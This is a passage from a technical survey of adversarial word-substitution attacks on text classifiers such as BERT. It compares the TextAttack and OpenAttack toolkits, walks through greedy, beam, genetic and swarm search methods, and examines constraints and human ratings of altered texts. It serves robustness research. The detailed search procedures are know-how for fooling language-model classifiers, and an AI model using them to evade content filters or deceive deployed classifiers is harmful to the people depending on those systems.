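Nine of the 18 pairs agree to within three points, all of them for TextFooler or the swarm attack. Eight pairs differ by more than seven points. The rebuilt attack is more successful in 14 of the 18 pairs.

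The samples are too large for chance to explain the biggest gaps. If TextFooler's true success rate on IMDB reviews were 85%, the probability of it succeeding on every review in a sample of about 100 would be less than one in a million. On AG News, with 1,000 inputs, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three points or so, and TextFooler's rate fell by seven. But the swarm attack's rise from 98.7% to 100% on IMDB could easily be due to chance.

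Morris and colleagues explain the differences for three of the five attacks. For the genetic attack, they ran the later, faster version, whose stricter fluency rule is a reasonable explanation for the drop from 97% to 73%. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about their recipe for the original attack.

Their explanation for BAE, that the two LSTMs use different embeddings, is weaker. BAE takes its words from BERT, so it's not clear how much the embeddings matter. The difference in embeddings also can't explain why BAE's success rate rose by 13 and 10 points against BERT, which is not an LSTM.

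To explain the swarm attack's rises, they point to the merged HowNet synonyms. That explanation fits the small rises on the other datasets, but it fits the 13-point rise on SNLI less well.

They give no reason for the differences in TextFooler and DeepWordBug. The DeepWordBug difference may arise partly because Gao and colleagues reported the effect of a fixed number of edits instead of a success rate. For TextFooler, the victim models are an obvious possible cause. All of TextAttack's runs used its own pre-trained models, and a BERT classifier that someone else trained on IMDB can be easier or harder to fool.

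The share of words that TextFooler changed on SNLI also fell, from 18.5% to 7.2%, although its success rate was almost unchanged. This could be because TextAttack divides the number of changed words by the combined length of the premise and hypothesis, in which case the attack may have changed about as many words as before.

The table is only a partial test of the recipes because it compares a new implementation on a new victim model with an old implementation on an old one. A gap could come from either change, and two errors could cancel out. Running the original code and the recipe on the same model and inputs would have shown whether the recipe reproduces the original attack. The table does show that these published success rates can change by 10 or 20 points when someone else repeats the experiment in good faith. Many of the improvements claimed for new attacks were no larger than that.

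### OpenAttack

*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) presents its seven-module toolkit as a complement to TextAttack. TextProcessor splits and analyses text, and Victim wraps the model under attack. Attacker contains the attacks, which can use AttackAssist for substitute words and characters. Metric measures the quality of a perturbation, AttackEval runs the attacks and reports the results, and DataManager downloads data and models.

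OpenAttack differs from TextAttack mainly in its Attacker module, where each attack is a separate program that takes an input and returns an adversarial example or nothing. An attack can take substitutes from AttackAssist and use measures from Metric as constraints, but it doesn't have to, nor does it have to keep its search separate from its other parts. Zeng and colleagues chose this design because they considered it hard to fit all attacks into one scheme.

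The OpenAttack paper classifies attacks by the size of the unit they change and by their access to the victim model. It calls white-box attacks gradient-based and divides black-box attacks into three groups. Score-based attacks need the probability of each label, decision-based attacks need only the predicted label, and blind attacks do not query the model when they create a perturbation. OpenAttack's Victim module follows the same division, with separate functions for gradients, scores and labels. A user writes only the functions that the chosen attack needs.

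| Unit changed | Gradients | Scores | Label only | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | HotFlip, UAT | DeepWordBug | – | VIPER |
| Words | FD, HotFlip, UAT | TextFooler, PWWS, genetic attack, particle swarm attack, BERT-ATTACK, BAE | – | – |
| Words and characters together | TextBugger | TextBugger | – | – |
| Sentences | – | – | SEA, GAN | SCPN |

TextAttack lacked six of these 15 attacks at the time. SEA, SCPN and GAN rewrite whole sentences. FD uses gradients to pick substitute words, and VIPER replaces letters with others that look similar. UAT finds a universal trigger, which is a single change that it applies to every input. Later documentation in OpenAttack's repository still lists the same 15 attacks.

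Zeng and colleagues also advertised support for Chinese and running several processes at once. To add a language, a user has to change only TextProcessor, although an attack also needs a source of substitutes in that language. With two processes instead of one, the swarm attack's average time per input fell from 102 to 52 seconds. The GAN attack's rose from 0.6 to 2 seconds because starting the extra process took longer than the attack itself.

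Neither feature is unique to OpenAttack any more. TextAttack also has a parallel mode, and its documentation lists a paper by its developers on adapting English attacks to Chinese. The developers had earlier shown how to run PWWS on a French model by replacing the English WordNet with a French one.

### Why paraphrase attacks fit poorly into four parts

A word-swap attack changes a text in small steps, and the search uses the score after each step to choose the next. SCPN paraphrases a complete sentence with a neural network, so like other attacks that generate a whole text at once, it has no intermediate text to improve. Constraints on individual words don't apply either, because a word in the paraphrase may have no counterpart in the original. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues leave the share of changed words blank for all three sentence-level attacks.

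A paraphrasing attack such as SCPN could be forced into the scheme. The transformation would return a set of paraphrases, a sentence encoder would reject those too far from the original, and the search would try the rest one by one. TextAttack includes such a paraphraser for data augmentation, which translates a text into another language and back. But the search would have few candidates to try. SCPN averaged only 11 queries per input in Zeng and colleagues' test, compared with 130 for TextFooler, so replacing its search with a genetic algorithm would make little sense.

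Some attacks, such as SEA and UAT, don't search separately for each input. They learn a rule or a trigger from many examples and apply it to every input, using about two queries each time. That count doesn't include the work of learning the rule or trigger. TextAttack's attack object handles one input at a time, so the learning would have to happen outside it.

### What the looser design gains and loses

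OpenAttack's design makes it easier to add an unusual attack, while still letting all attacks run on the same victim model and inputs, with the same measures of success, efficiency and text quality. This removes several of the differences that made the early papers impossible to compare, but attacks still differ in what they are allowed to change.

Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 attacks on BERT with 1,000 correctly classified SST-2 inputs. They wrote that it was hard to impose many constraints on such different attacks, so the only restriction they applied to all of them was a maximum of 500 queries per input. TextFooler succeeded on 90% of inputs, BERT-ATTACK on 87%, SCPN on 68%, GAN on 41% and VIPER on 27%.

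The table also gives the quality of the altered texts. GAN's outputs had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.26, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler's. Many of GAN's outputs had probably lost the original meaning, in which case the new label might be correct.

The same measure does not suit every attack, though. VIPER only swaps letters for look-alikes, and a person can often still read the result, but it scored 0.22, even lower than GAN, because the encoder handles the altered words poorly. A common threshold would therefore have rejected VIPER's readable texts along with GAN's bad paraphrases. This supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to leave the constraints unchanged, but it also means nobody can rank the 15 attacks from their table.

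The 500-query limit also favored attacks that need few queries. In TextAttack, against BERT on SST-2, the genetic attack needed an average of 1,029 queries per input, the swarm attack 3,745, and TextFooler 130. If the versions in OpenAttack behave similarly, the limit must have stopped many of the genetic and swarm searches early, but would hardly have affected TextFooler.

The TextAttack and OpenAttack papers both test five of the same attacks against BERT on SST-2, so comparing their results shows how much the choice of toolkit affects an attack's success rate.

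| Attack | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% |
| Particle swarm attack | 91.3% | 82% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% |
| BAE | 66.6% | 77% |
| Genetic attack | 46.5% | 36% |

DeepWordBug beats BAE by 15 points in TextAttack and loses to it by 31 in OpenAttack. The query limit can't be the reason, because DeepWordBug used only 22 queries on average. Each group trained its own victim models, which may account for some of the gap, but their versions of the attacks must also differ. BAE changed 14.5% of the words in TextAttack and 68% in OpenAttack, perhaps because OpenAttack's version also inserts words. Zeng and colleagues say they confirmed their implementations by comparing them with published results, but print no published figures next to their own.

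To trace such a gap in TextAttack, a researcher could print each attack's parts and settings and compare them line by line. In OpenAttack, much of this information is in the code of each attack. To test whether a new search method is better than an old one in OpenAttack, the researcher would first have to separate the search from the rest of both attacks' code, which would mean rebuilding much of TextAttack. OpenAttack is more useful for testing a victim model against as many kinds of attack as possible.

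### Toolkits for other tasks

Other groups have built toolkits for tasks that neither framework was designed around. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) names two English-only toolkits, SeqAttack (2021) for attacking named entity recognition and RobustQA (2023) for attacking question answering. Named entity recognition models mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Cao and colleagues work on Tibetan, for which they had to develop their own sources of substitutes, including a database of syllables that look alike. They also have people check the results, because automatic attacks produce so many invalid or ambiguous texts.

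### The warning against comparing recipes as they come

Morris and colleagues wrote in 2020 that TextAttack made it possible for the first time to compare the published attacks "in a standardized setting". One command runs any recipe on any of the library's models. In *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, TextAttack's developers advise against ranking recipes by success rate. Each recipe keeps the constraints and thresholds of the paper it comes from, so a higher success rate could come from a better search, a better transformation or a larger search space.

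BAE and BERT-ATTACK look similar in the overview of the recipes. Both take words from BERT, use greedy search with word importance ranking, and require a minimum cosine similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder. But the minimum is about 0.94 for BAE and 0.2 for BERT-ATTACK. BAE applies its threshold to a window of 15 words and skips the test for shorter texts, while BERT-ATTACK compares whole texts and may change up to 40% of the words. BAE also checks parts of speech. If BERT-ATTACK succeeded more often, its loose threshold would be a more likely reason than its search method.

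The standardized setting thus covers the victim model, the data and the code, but the user has to standardize the constraints. TextAttack makes this easy enough, because the user can name each part in the command instead of naming a recipe. One example on the package page combines embedding neighbours with beam search and allows at most two changed words, each with the same part of speech as the original and a similarity of at least 0.8. Running the command again with only the search method changed gives the kind of comparison that the early papers lacked.

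## Greedy, beam, importance-ranked, genetic and swarm search, step by step

Yoo and colleagues gave every search method in their comparison the same subroutine. It takes a text and the position of one word, and returns every version of the text that has a substitute for that word and meets the constraints. They also let each search change any given word only once. The searches therefore differ only in which positions they try and how they use the scores of the returned texts.

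An invented text with three changeable words, A, B and C, shows most of the differences between the search methods. Each word has one substitute, and AB stands for the text with words A and B changed. The victim model has two labels, so a text fools it by scoring above 0.5.

| Changed words | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

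BC is the only adversarial example. Changing A helps more than any other single change, but it spoils the pair.

### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search always continues from the best text it has just seen:

1. Generate every valid text that changes one more word of the current text.
2. Score all of them on the victim model.
3. Take the text with the highest score, and stop if it fools the model.
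4. Otherwise make it the current text and return to step 1, until no valid changes remain.

On the invented text, greedy search scores A, B and C and picks A. It then chooses AB (0.42) over AC (0.41), moves on to ABC (0.45), and fails because it has no words left to change. It has tested six of the seven possible perturbations. It missed BC, the only one that works, because every text it tested after the first step included the change to A.

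Beam search keeps several texts at each step. The number it keeps, b, is the width of the beam:

1. Start with the original as the only text in the beam.
2. For each text in the beam, generate every valid text that changes one more word.
3. Score all of them, and stop if the best one fools the model.
4. Otherwise keep the b texts with the highest scores, discard the rest and return to step 2.

A beam of width 2 keeps A and B after the first step. From A it reaches AB and AC, and from B it reaches AB again and BC, which succeeds. Greedy search is beam search with width 1. According to TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference*, the library implements it that way, and its beam search has a default width of 8.

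A wider beam makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the text had a fourth word D that scored 0.38 by itself, the beam of width 2 would keep A and D. Every later text would then contain one of those two changes, so the search could no longer reach BC.

### Greedy search with word importance ranking

Greedy search compares all remaining words again after every change. Word importance ranking saves most of this work by fixing the order at the start:

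1. Estimate how important each word in the original text is to the prediction.
2. Go to the most important word that the search has not yet tried.
3. Score all its valid substitutes and keep the best one.
4. Stop if the new text fools the model. Otherwise return to step 2, until no words remain.

Yoo and colleagues tested five ways of ordering the words:

- **Unknown token.** The search replaces each word in turn with the placeholder that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary, and measures how much the score changes. This ranking comes from DeepWordBug.
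- **Deletion.** The search deletes each word in turn and measures the same change, as TextFooler does.
- **PWWS.** The search multiplies the effect of the unknown token by the largest gain that any substitute for the word brings.
- **Gradient.** The search computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each word and ranks the words by its size. This takes one backward pass, but it requires white-box access.
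- **Random order.** This serves as a control, to show whether ranking the words helps at all.

The unknown-token and deletion rankings measure how much the prediction depends on a word, not how much a valid substitute would change the prediction. "Perfect" may be the most important word in a review, but if all its valid substitutes are equally positive, changing it first gains little. PWWS avoids this problem by trying every substitute for every word before ranking the words, which takes as many queries as the first step of greedy search.

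The exact PWWS ranking depends on the implementation. TextAttack passes the unknown-token scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the most important word can get at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the least important one. The effects of the best substitutes can differ by far more than that, so they will usually decide the order.

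The code also multiplies by the best substitute's score, whereas Yoo and colleagues describe multiplying by the gain over the original score. The difference is negligible if the original scores 0.01, but it can change the order if the model's confidence was low from the start.

The pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues give for ranked search probably contains a mistake. Read literally, it ends the search at the first word that has no valid substitute, but their description says that the search continues until it succeeds or has changed every word. Anyone who copied the pseudocode exactly would build a much weaker attack.

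A fixed order can beat ordinary greedy search by luck. If a ranking puts A last in the invented text, the search changes B and C first and succeeds. A random order puts A last one time in three, while greedy search fails on this text every time. Results on a handful of inputs are therefore weak evidence of which search is better.

### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm with a population of 60 texts and at most 20 generations, and Yoo and colleagues kept both settings:

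1. Make 60 copies of the original and change one word in each. Pick the word at random, favouring words with many substitutes, then score its valid substitutes and keep the best.
2. Stop if the highest-scoring text in the population fools the model.
3. Otherwise copy that text unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 59 places with children. For each child, draw two parents at random, favouring those with high scores, and combine them by crossover.
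5. Change one more word in each child, in the same way as in step 1.
6. Return to step 2 until the generations run out.

Crossover takes each word of the child text from one parent or the other with equal probability. Suppose one parent has changed only B and the other only C. The child is equally likely to be B, C, BC or the original text, so one child in four is BC, the adversarial example that greedy search missed. On longer texts, a single crossover can combine several useful changes from each parent, while greedy and beam search add only one change at a time.

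The disadvantage of the genetic algorithm is its randomness, which means two runs on the same input can end differently. Greedy and beam search give the same result every time if the victim model is deterministic.

The rule for choosing parents also varies between implementations. Alzantot and colleagues made a text's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. TextAttack instead uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.3, a setting that controls how strongly differences in score affect that chance. If two texts score 0.02 and 0.01, the better one is twice as likely to become a parent under the proportional rule, but only about 3% more likely under the softmax. In early generations, when all scores may still be low, TextAttack therefore gives every text nearly the same chance of becoming a parent.

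### Particle swarm optimization

Particle swarm optimization comes from work in the 1990s on problems with continuous variables, inspired by flocks of birds. Each candidate solution, or particle, has a position and a velocity, and the algorithm steers it toward the best positions found so far. A text has no position halfway between two words, so *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* turns velocity into a probability of copying a word. The search uses 60 particles and at most 20 rounds:

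1. Make 60 copies of the original and substitute one word in each. Give every word position in every copy a random velocity between −V and V, where V is a fixed maximum.
2. Record the best text that each particle has reached so far, and the best text that any particle has reached.
3. Stop if any current text fools the model.
4. Update the velocities with the formula below.
5. Decide at random whether to move the particle toward its own best text. If so, copy each word from that text with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the velocity at that position. Then do the same with the swarm's best text.
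6. Decide at random whether to substitute one more word, which is called mutation.
7. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out.

The velocity at each position changes according to

v ← ωv + (1 − ω) × [I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

Here x is the particle's current word, and p and g are the words at that position in the particle's own best text and the swarm's best text. The function I compares two words and returns 1 or −1. The weight ω sets how much of the old velocity remains and falls from 0.8 toward 0.2 during the search. The probability of moving toward the particle's own best text falls over the same range, while the probability of moving toward the swarm's best text rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the swarm's best text later.

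Mutation becomes less likely as the search changes more words. If it has changed E of a text's D words, the probability of mutation is 1 − 2E/D, or zero if that is negative. A 20-word text has a 90% chance of mutating after one word has changed and no chance after ten have.

The paper's formula sets I to 1 when the two words are the same and −1 when they differ. This makes copying least likely where the particle differs from the best text, although those are the only positions where copying would change anything. TextAttack's code reverses the signs, which fits the idea of moving toward the best text much better. The code also sets V to 3 instead of the paper's 1, so a single velocity can produce copying probabilities from about 5% to 95%, instead of 27% to 73%.

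A GitHub user reported a further problem in TextAttack's swarm search. The function that moves a particle takes the particle's text first and the best text second, but the quoted code passes them in the opposite order. The search would then start from the best text and copy in words from the particle. This undoes the effect of the reversed signs, so the particle again tends to keep its own words where the two texts differ. If Yoo and colleagues ran the same code in their benchmark, their swarm results come from a somewhat different algorithm than intended. The results could still be good, because the search scores every text it produces in the same way.

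TextAttack has since added two related methods. LEAP, the newer swarm variant, draws its starting velocities from a distribution that produces mostly small values and occasional large ones, and TextAttack's code computes a separate ω for each particle. Differential evolution also uses a population, but it works only with transformations written for it, so a researcher can't swap it into an existing attack to compare it with the other searches.

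### When combined texts break the constraints

In genetic and swarm searches, combining two valid texts may produce an invalid one. Suppose an attack may change at most four words of a 20-word text. One parent has changed words 1 to 4, and the other has changed words 5 to 8. Their child inherits each of the eight changes with probability one half, so it exceeds the limit in 93 cases out of 256, or 36%.

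This violation did not inflate the genetic attack's published success rate, because Alzantot and colleagues counted any attack that exceeded the limit as a failure. Their fluency rule offered less protection, because the language model scores each substitute in the text as it stands at that moment. If one parent has a new third word and the other has a new fourth word, the model has scored each new word only beside an original word. The child can inherit both new words, and the original procedure never checks how they read together. The child can also violate a sentence-similarity limit when each parent's changes stay just within it but the combined changes do not.

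The version by Yoo and colleagues checks each child and retries up to 20 times, so with a failure rate of 36% per attempt, the search would almost always find a valid child. TextAttack's swarm search also makes up to 20 further attempts. If they all fail, it is meant to leave the particle where it was, but with the arguments in the order that the GitHub report describes, it would replace the particle with a copy of the best text.

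These constraint checks don't call the victim model, so they add no queries, but they can be slow if they use a sentence encoder.

In TextAttack's code, the recipe for the original genetic attack leaves the check off, presumably to stay close to the published attack. A clumsy combination introduced by crossover can then survive, because the recipe's later fluency checks cover only the latest change.

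### Query counts in the worst case

Suppose a text has 20 words with 8 substitutes each, all substitutes pass the constraints, and the attack never succeeds. The counts below leave out the first query on the original text.

Importance ranking by unknown token or deletion uses one query to rank each of the 20 words, then tries all 8 substitutes for each word, for a total of 20 + 20 × 8 = 180 queries. PWWS also tries every substitute before ranking the words, which adds 160 queries and brings the total to 340. Eight of these are repeats, because ranking has already scored the substitutes for the first word searched. Random order needs only 160 queries, and gradient ranking needs 160 plus a backward pass.

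Greedy search tries 8 substitutes for each of 20 words, then for each of the remaining 19, and so on down to the last word, for a total of 8 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 8 × 210 = 1,680 substitutions.

Beam search of width 8 also starts with 160 queries, because the beam contains only the original text at first. It then extends 8 texts at each step, which takes up to 8 × 8 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 64 × 190 = 12,160 queries, for a total of at most 12,320. The number of different texts is lower, because two texts in the beam often lead to the same new text, as A and B both led to AB.

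For the genetic algorithm, the first population takes 60 × 8 = 480 queries. Each of the 20 generations then has 59 children with 8 substitutes each to try, which adds 20 × 59 × 8 = 9,440 queries. The total is at most 9,920 if the search reuses scores it already has.

The swarm search uses far more queries, almost all of them for mutation. Before TextAttack's version mutates a particle, it scores every substitute for every word that the particle has not yet changed. It then picks one word at random, favouring those whose best substitute raises the score most. The scoring takes up to 160 queries per particle, or 20 × 60 × 160 = 192,000 over the whole search. A comment in the code calls this step "very slow". The swarm paper describes mutation as substituting a word at random, which would not require scoring the substitutes first. Scoring only the resulting texts would take about 1,260 queries.

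The table also shows the limits for a text twice as long. In the growth column, W is the number of words, T the number of substitutes per word, b the beam width, p the population size and g the number of generations or rounds.

| Search | Growth | Limit for 20 words | Limit for 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by unknown token or deletion | W × T | 180 | 360 |
| Ranking by PWWS | W × T | 340 | 680 |
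| Greedy | W² × T | 1,680 | 6,560 |
| Beam of width 8 | b × W² × T | 12,320 | 50,240 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 9,920 | 9,920 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 192,000 | 384,000 |

The limit for importance ranking grows linearly with length, while the limits for greedy and beam search grow quadratically, so doubling the length doubles the first and roughly quadruples the other two. Greedy search is slower because it must compare all remaining words at each of up to W steps, whereas ranked search compares the words only once.

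The genetic algorithm's query limit doesn't depend on the length of the text, since each child tries substitutes for just one word. This can be wasteful on short texts. "Perfect performance by the actor" has only 728 perturbations, so a search with a limit of 9,920 queries would mostly repeat itself. On a long review, the same number of queries covers a much smaller part of the search space.

Running time can also grow with text length, even when the query limit stays the same. In the original experiments, a successful genetic attack took an average of 43.5 seconds on IMDB and 5 seconds on SNLI. The victim model takes more time to process IMDB's longer texts, and the search probably needed more generations to change enough words.

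The amount of computation a population method needs depends on settings that differ between implementations. OpenAttack's genetic attack has a default population of 20, a third of the size Alzantot and colleagues used. If Zeng and colleagues used this default, it may partly explain why their genetic attack did worse than TextAttack's. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) describes a genetic search with a population of 10 and at most 10 generations. Even at that size, it took about 250% more time per example than greedy search, and limited computing power ruled out a much larger population.

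All these figures are upper limits. A search stops as soon as it succeeds, so it often uses far fewer queries. Every method therefore appears efficient against a victim model that is easy to fool, and the methods' query counts differ most clearly on inputs that resist attack.

### Diminishing returns and the guarantee for greedy search

Greedy search failed on the invented text because B and C are worth more together than their separate scores suggest. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) looked for conditions under which this cannot happen. They prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every classifier. Greedy search can still come close to the best set if each change adds less as more changes are made.

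For a set S of words, let f(S) be the highest score that an attacker can reach by changing only words in S. The attacker need not change all of them. In the invented text, f({A, B, C}) is therefore 0.60, the score of BC, even though changing all three words scores only 0.45. The function f is submodular if, whenever X is a subset of Y and w is a word outside Y,

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y)

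Under this rule, adding a word to a set never raises f by more than adding it to a subset of that set. The invented text violates the rule. Adding C to {A} raises f from 0.40 to 0.41, a gain of 0.01, while adding C to {A, B} raises it from 0.42 to 0.60, a gain of 0.18.

By definition, f never decreases as the set grows. If f is also submodular, choosing m words greedily reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest value that any m words can reach, by a classic result from 1978.

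This guarantee doesn't ensure that an attack succeeds, because the score must also cross a threshold. Suppose the attacker may change two words of the invented text. The best pair scores 0.60, and 63% of that is 0.38, which is too low to fool the model. Greedy search reaches 0.42, or 70% of the best score. That is more than the guarantee requires, even though f isn't submodular here, but the attack still fails. With two labels, the guarantee ensures success only if the best possible text scores at least about 0.79.

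The guarantee also applies to a slightly different procedure from the one attackers run. A greedy search on f itself would find 0.60 after choosing A, B and C, because f allows it to change A back. Ordinary greedy search keeps every change, so it ends at 0.45.

Lei and colleagues give conditions under which two simplified kinds of classifier make f submodular. One is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's strongest response. If one swap has already produced a strong response, another swap that affects the same filter adds less or nothing. Their theorem assumes that:

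- the network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no final softmax
- the windows do not overlap
- the weights that combine the filter responses are never negative
- no substitute lowers the response of any filter

The other is a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state as it reads the words in order. Its hidden state must be a single number, and the weights on the previous state and the output must be positive. The activation function, which produces each new state, must never decrease and must be concave, so that equal increases in its input have less and less effect. This condition is demanding because ReLU, a common choice, is convex, and sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs.

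The theorem for the convolutional network also seems to require that each word have only one substitute. Suppose three filters start at 0 and the network adds up their strongest responses. Word 1 has two substitutes, one that raises filters 1 and 2 to 1 and another that raises only filter 3 to 1. Word 2's only substitute raises filter 1 to 1, and word 3's only substitute raises filter 2 to 1.

With word 1 alone, the best output is 2, and adding word 3 leaves it at 2. With words 1 and 2, the best output is also 2, but adding word 3 raises it to 3, because word 1 can switch to its other substitute. This example meets all the stated assumptions, yet the returns increase. The proof treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences, and these are not always equal. The problem disappears when each word has only one substitute. It also doesn't arise for the recurrent network,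 because there the best substitute for each word is the same whatever else has changed.

The theorems explain why greedy search might work, but they give no guarantee for the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments, let alone for BERT, because those networks differ from the ones in the theorems. Their recurrent network was an LSTM with 512 hidden units, and they left 5% dropout on in the convolutional network during the attack.

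Lei and colleagues also proposed a search that can find some combinations that greedy search misses. It uses gradients to choose up to five words, then tries every combination of their substitutes. On the invented text it would find BC in one step. On their convolutional fake-news classifier, with at most 20% of the words changed, it succeeded on 45.4% of inputs, compared with 28.4% for a word-by-word greedy search, and took about a fifth of the time. They attribute part of the advantage to dropout, whose random noise can hide the effect of a single swap, so the advantage might be smaller against a model without such noise. The method depends on having few candidates, because five words with 8 substitutes each have 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations, counting the original words.

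Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, may be "approximately submodular", meaning roughly that successive changes to the text have diminishing returns. They presumably say this because, in their tests, greedy search came close to methods that need more computation. But greedy search can also do well without diminishing returns.

Suppose each swap adds 1 to the log-odds of the wrong label, whatever else has changed. From log-odds of −4, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.05, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50. Each gain is larger than the one before, so the score isn't submodular. Greedy search would still find the best set of changes, even if some swaps added more than others, because each swap's effect on the log-odds doesn't depend on the other swaps. The success of greedy search on BERT may therefore mean only that harmful interactions, like the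 one between A and the pair BC, are uncommon.

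## What constraints measure and how their thresholds set the success rate

TextFooler fooled a BERT classifier on 93.2% of Yelp reviews with its usual constraints, but on only 5.3% when Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints and kept the same search method. They chose the tighter thresholds by asking people whether altered texts still meant the same as the originals. The answers were much less favourable than the ratings in the TextFooler paper.

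### The four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues' *Reevaluating* paper divides constraints into four kinds and illustrates each with a changed version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Kind | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
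| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect that anyone altered the text | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

A text can break one constraint and satisfy the rest. The "winter's day" version is grammatical, differs from the original by only four letters, and would look normal to anyone who didn't know the sonnet.

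Synonym attacks such as TextFooler are designed to satisfy all four constraints. Misspelling attacks do not require grammaticality, and paraphrase attacks do not require overlap, since a good paraphrase may share few characters with the original.

### What the automatic checks miss

Overlap is the easiest to check because a program can count the character edits between two texts exactly, but the count doesn't measure changes in meaning. A single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "not" becomes "now", and a faithful paraphrase may take dozens of edits.

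Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules. It catches phrases such as "a grates, lanky flick", but it has trouble with MR, where the texts are all in lower case and already split into tokens. TextFooler uses a weaker check that compares parts of speech. "Compare" and "compares" are both verbs, so this check alone doesn't prevent "i can't compares". TextAttack's recipe also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Jin and colleagues list among their attack's errors "A man with headphones is motorcycle", in which "motorcycle" replaced "biking".

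Whether an attack preserves meaning is harder to check. Jin and colleagues compared the encoder's similarity scores with the share of words that TextFooler had changed. A linear fit explained 94% of the variation in similarity for classification and 97% for entailment, which they took as a sign that both measures are useful. But if the score depends mainly on how many words have changed, it is a poor measure of whether the new words mean the same as the old ones. Their regression seems to use averages over whole experiments, though, so the encoder may still separate good swaps from bad ones within a text.

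TextAttack's TextFooler recipe skips the encoder's sentence-similarity test for texts of fewer than 15 words. The test therefore didn't apply to a 13-word review in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The original code seems to have done much the same. BAE's developers kept most of TextFooler's settings, and according to comments in TextAttack's BAE recipe, their threshold for such short texts was so low that almost anything passed. This would explain why removing the sentence-similarity rule from TextFooler made so little difference on SNLI. The accuracies that Jin and colleagues report for BERT imply that TextFooler's success rate rose from 95.5% to 96.0% on SNLI and from 86.6% to 92.8% on MR.

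Non-suspicion has no standard automatic check. Morris and colleagues suggested training a classifier to tell real texts from altered ones. Five years later, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) found in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that hardly anyone had turned the idea into a working measure. They had people rate how suspicious texts from four attacks looked, then trained a regression model to predict the ratings. An attack can use these predictions to avoid suspicious-looking texts.

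Tonni and colleagues prefer grades to a yes-or-no answer because some altered texts are much more believable than others. Readers may take "gaced" for a typo of "graced", but they are much less likely to believe that a person wrote "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike".

### How people rated the altered texts

Morris and colleagues recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each combination of attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful perturbations at random and collected ten ratings of each. The judges saw each perturbation beside the original text and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that a valid perturbation should average at least 4 ("agree").

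TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, so both fell well short. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it uses a sentence encoder. It may also have done better because it changes fewer words. In the published IMDB results, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words against BERT, while the genetic attack changed 14.7%.

The judges often disagreed. On average, the most popular of the five answers received 5.09 of the ten votes, compared with about 3.8 if everyone had answered at random. The rating of any single text is therefore unreliable, though an average over 100 texts is much steadier.

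Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings for TextFooler. Their judges chose "similar" (1 point), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0), and the average on MR was 0.91. The later study's average on MR was 3.37 out of 5, or about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording of the question, since two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if one calls a film riveting and the other calls it baffling. This is plausible, but they report no results comparing the two wordings on the same texts. The victim models and the judges also differed. Jin and colleagues used university-educated native speakers who had passed a test batch, while the crowd workers were paid six cents per answer.

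Jin and colleagues also asked people to classify the texts, which tests more directly whether the victim model made a mistake. The labels for original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. An altered text can therefore lose some of the original's meaning and still expose a real error, because a clumsy negative review is still negative. Small changes in meaning matter more for entailment. If the premise mentions a kid and the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label changes from entailment to neutral.

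LanguageTool found more errors in the perturbed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, mistakes like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and mistakes like "to knew" rose from 2 to 123.

The last test measured suspicion. Judges saw original MR sentences shuffled with TextFooler's versions and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

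| | Judged real | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 814 | 186 |
| Altered texts | 430 | 570 |

The judges still accepted the altered texts as real in 43% of cases. They also mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones, so they would have flagged some altered texts even if the changes had been undetectable.

### Building TFAdjusted

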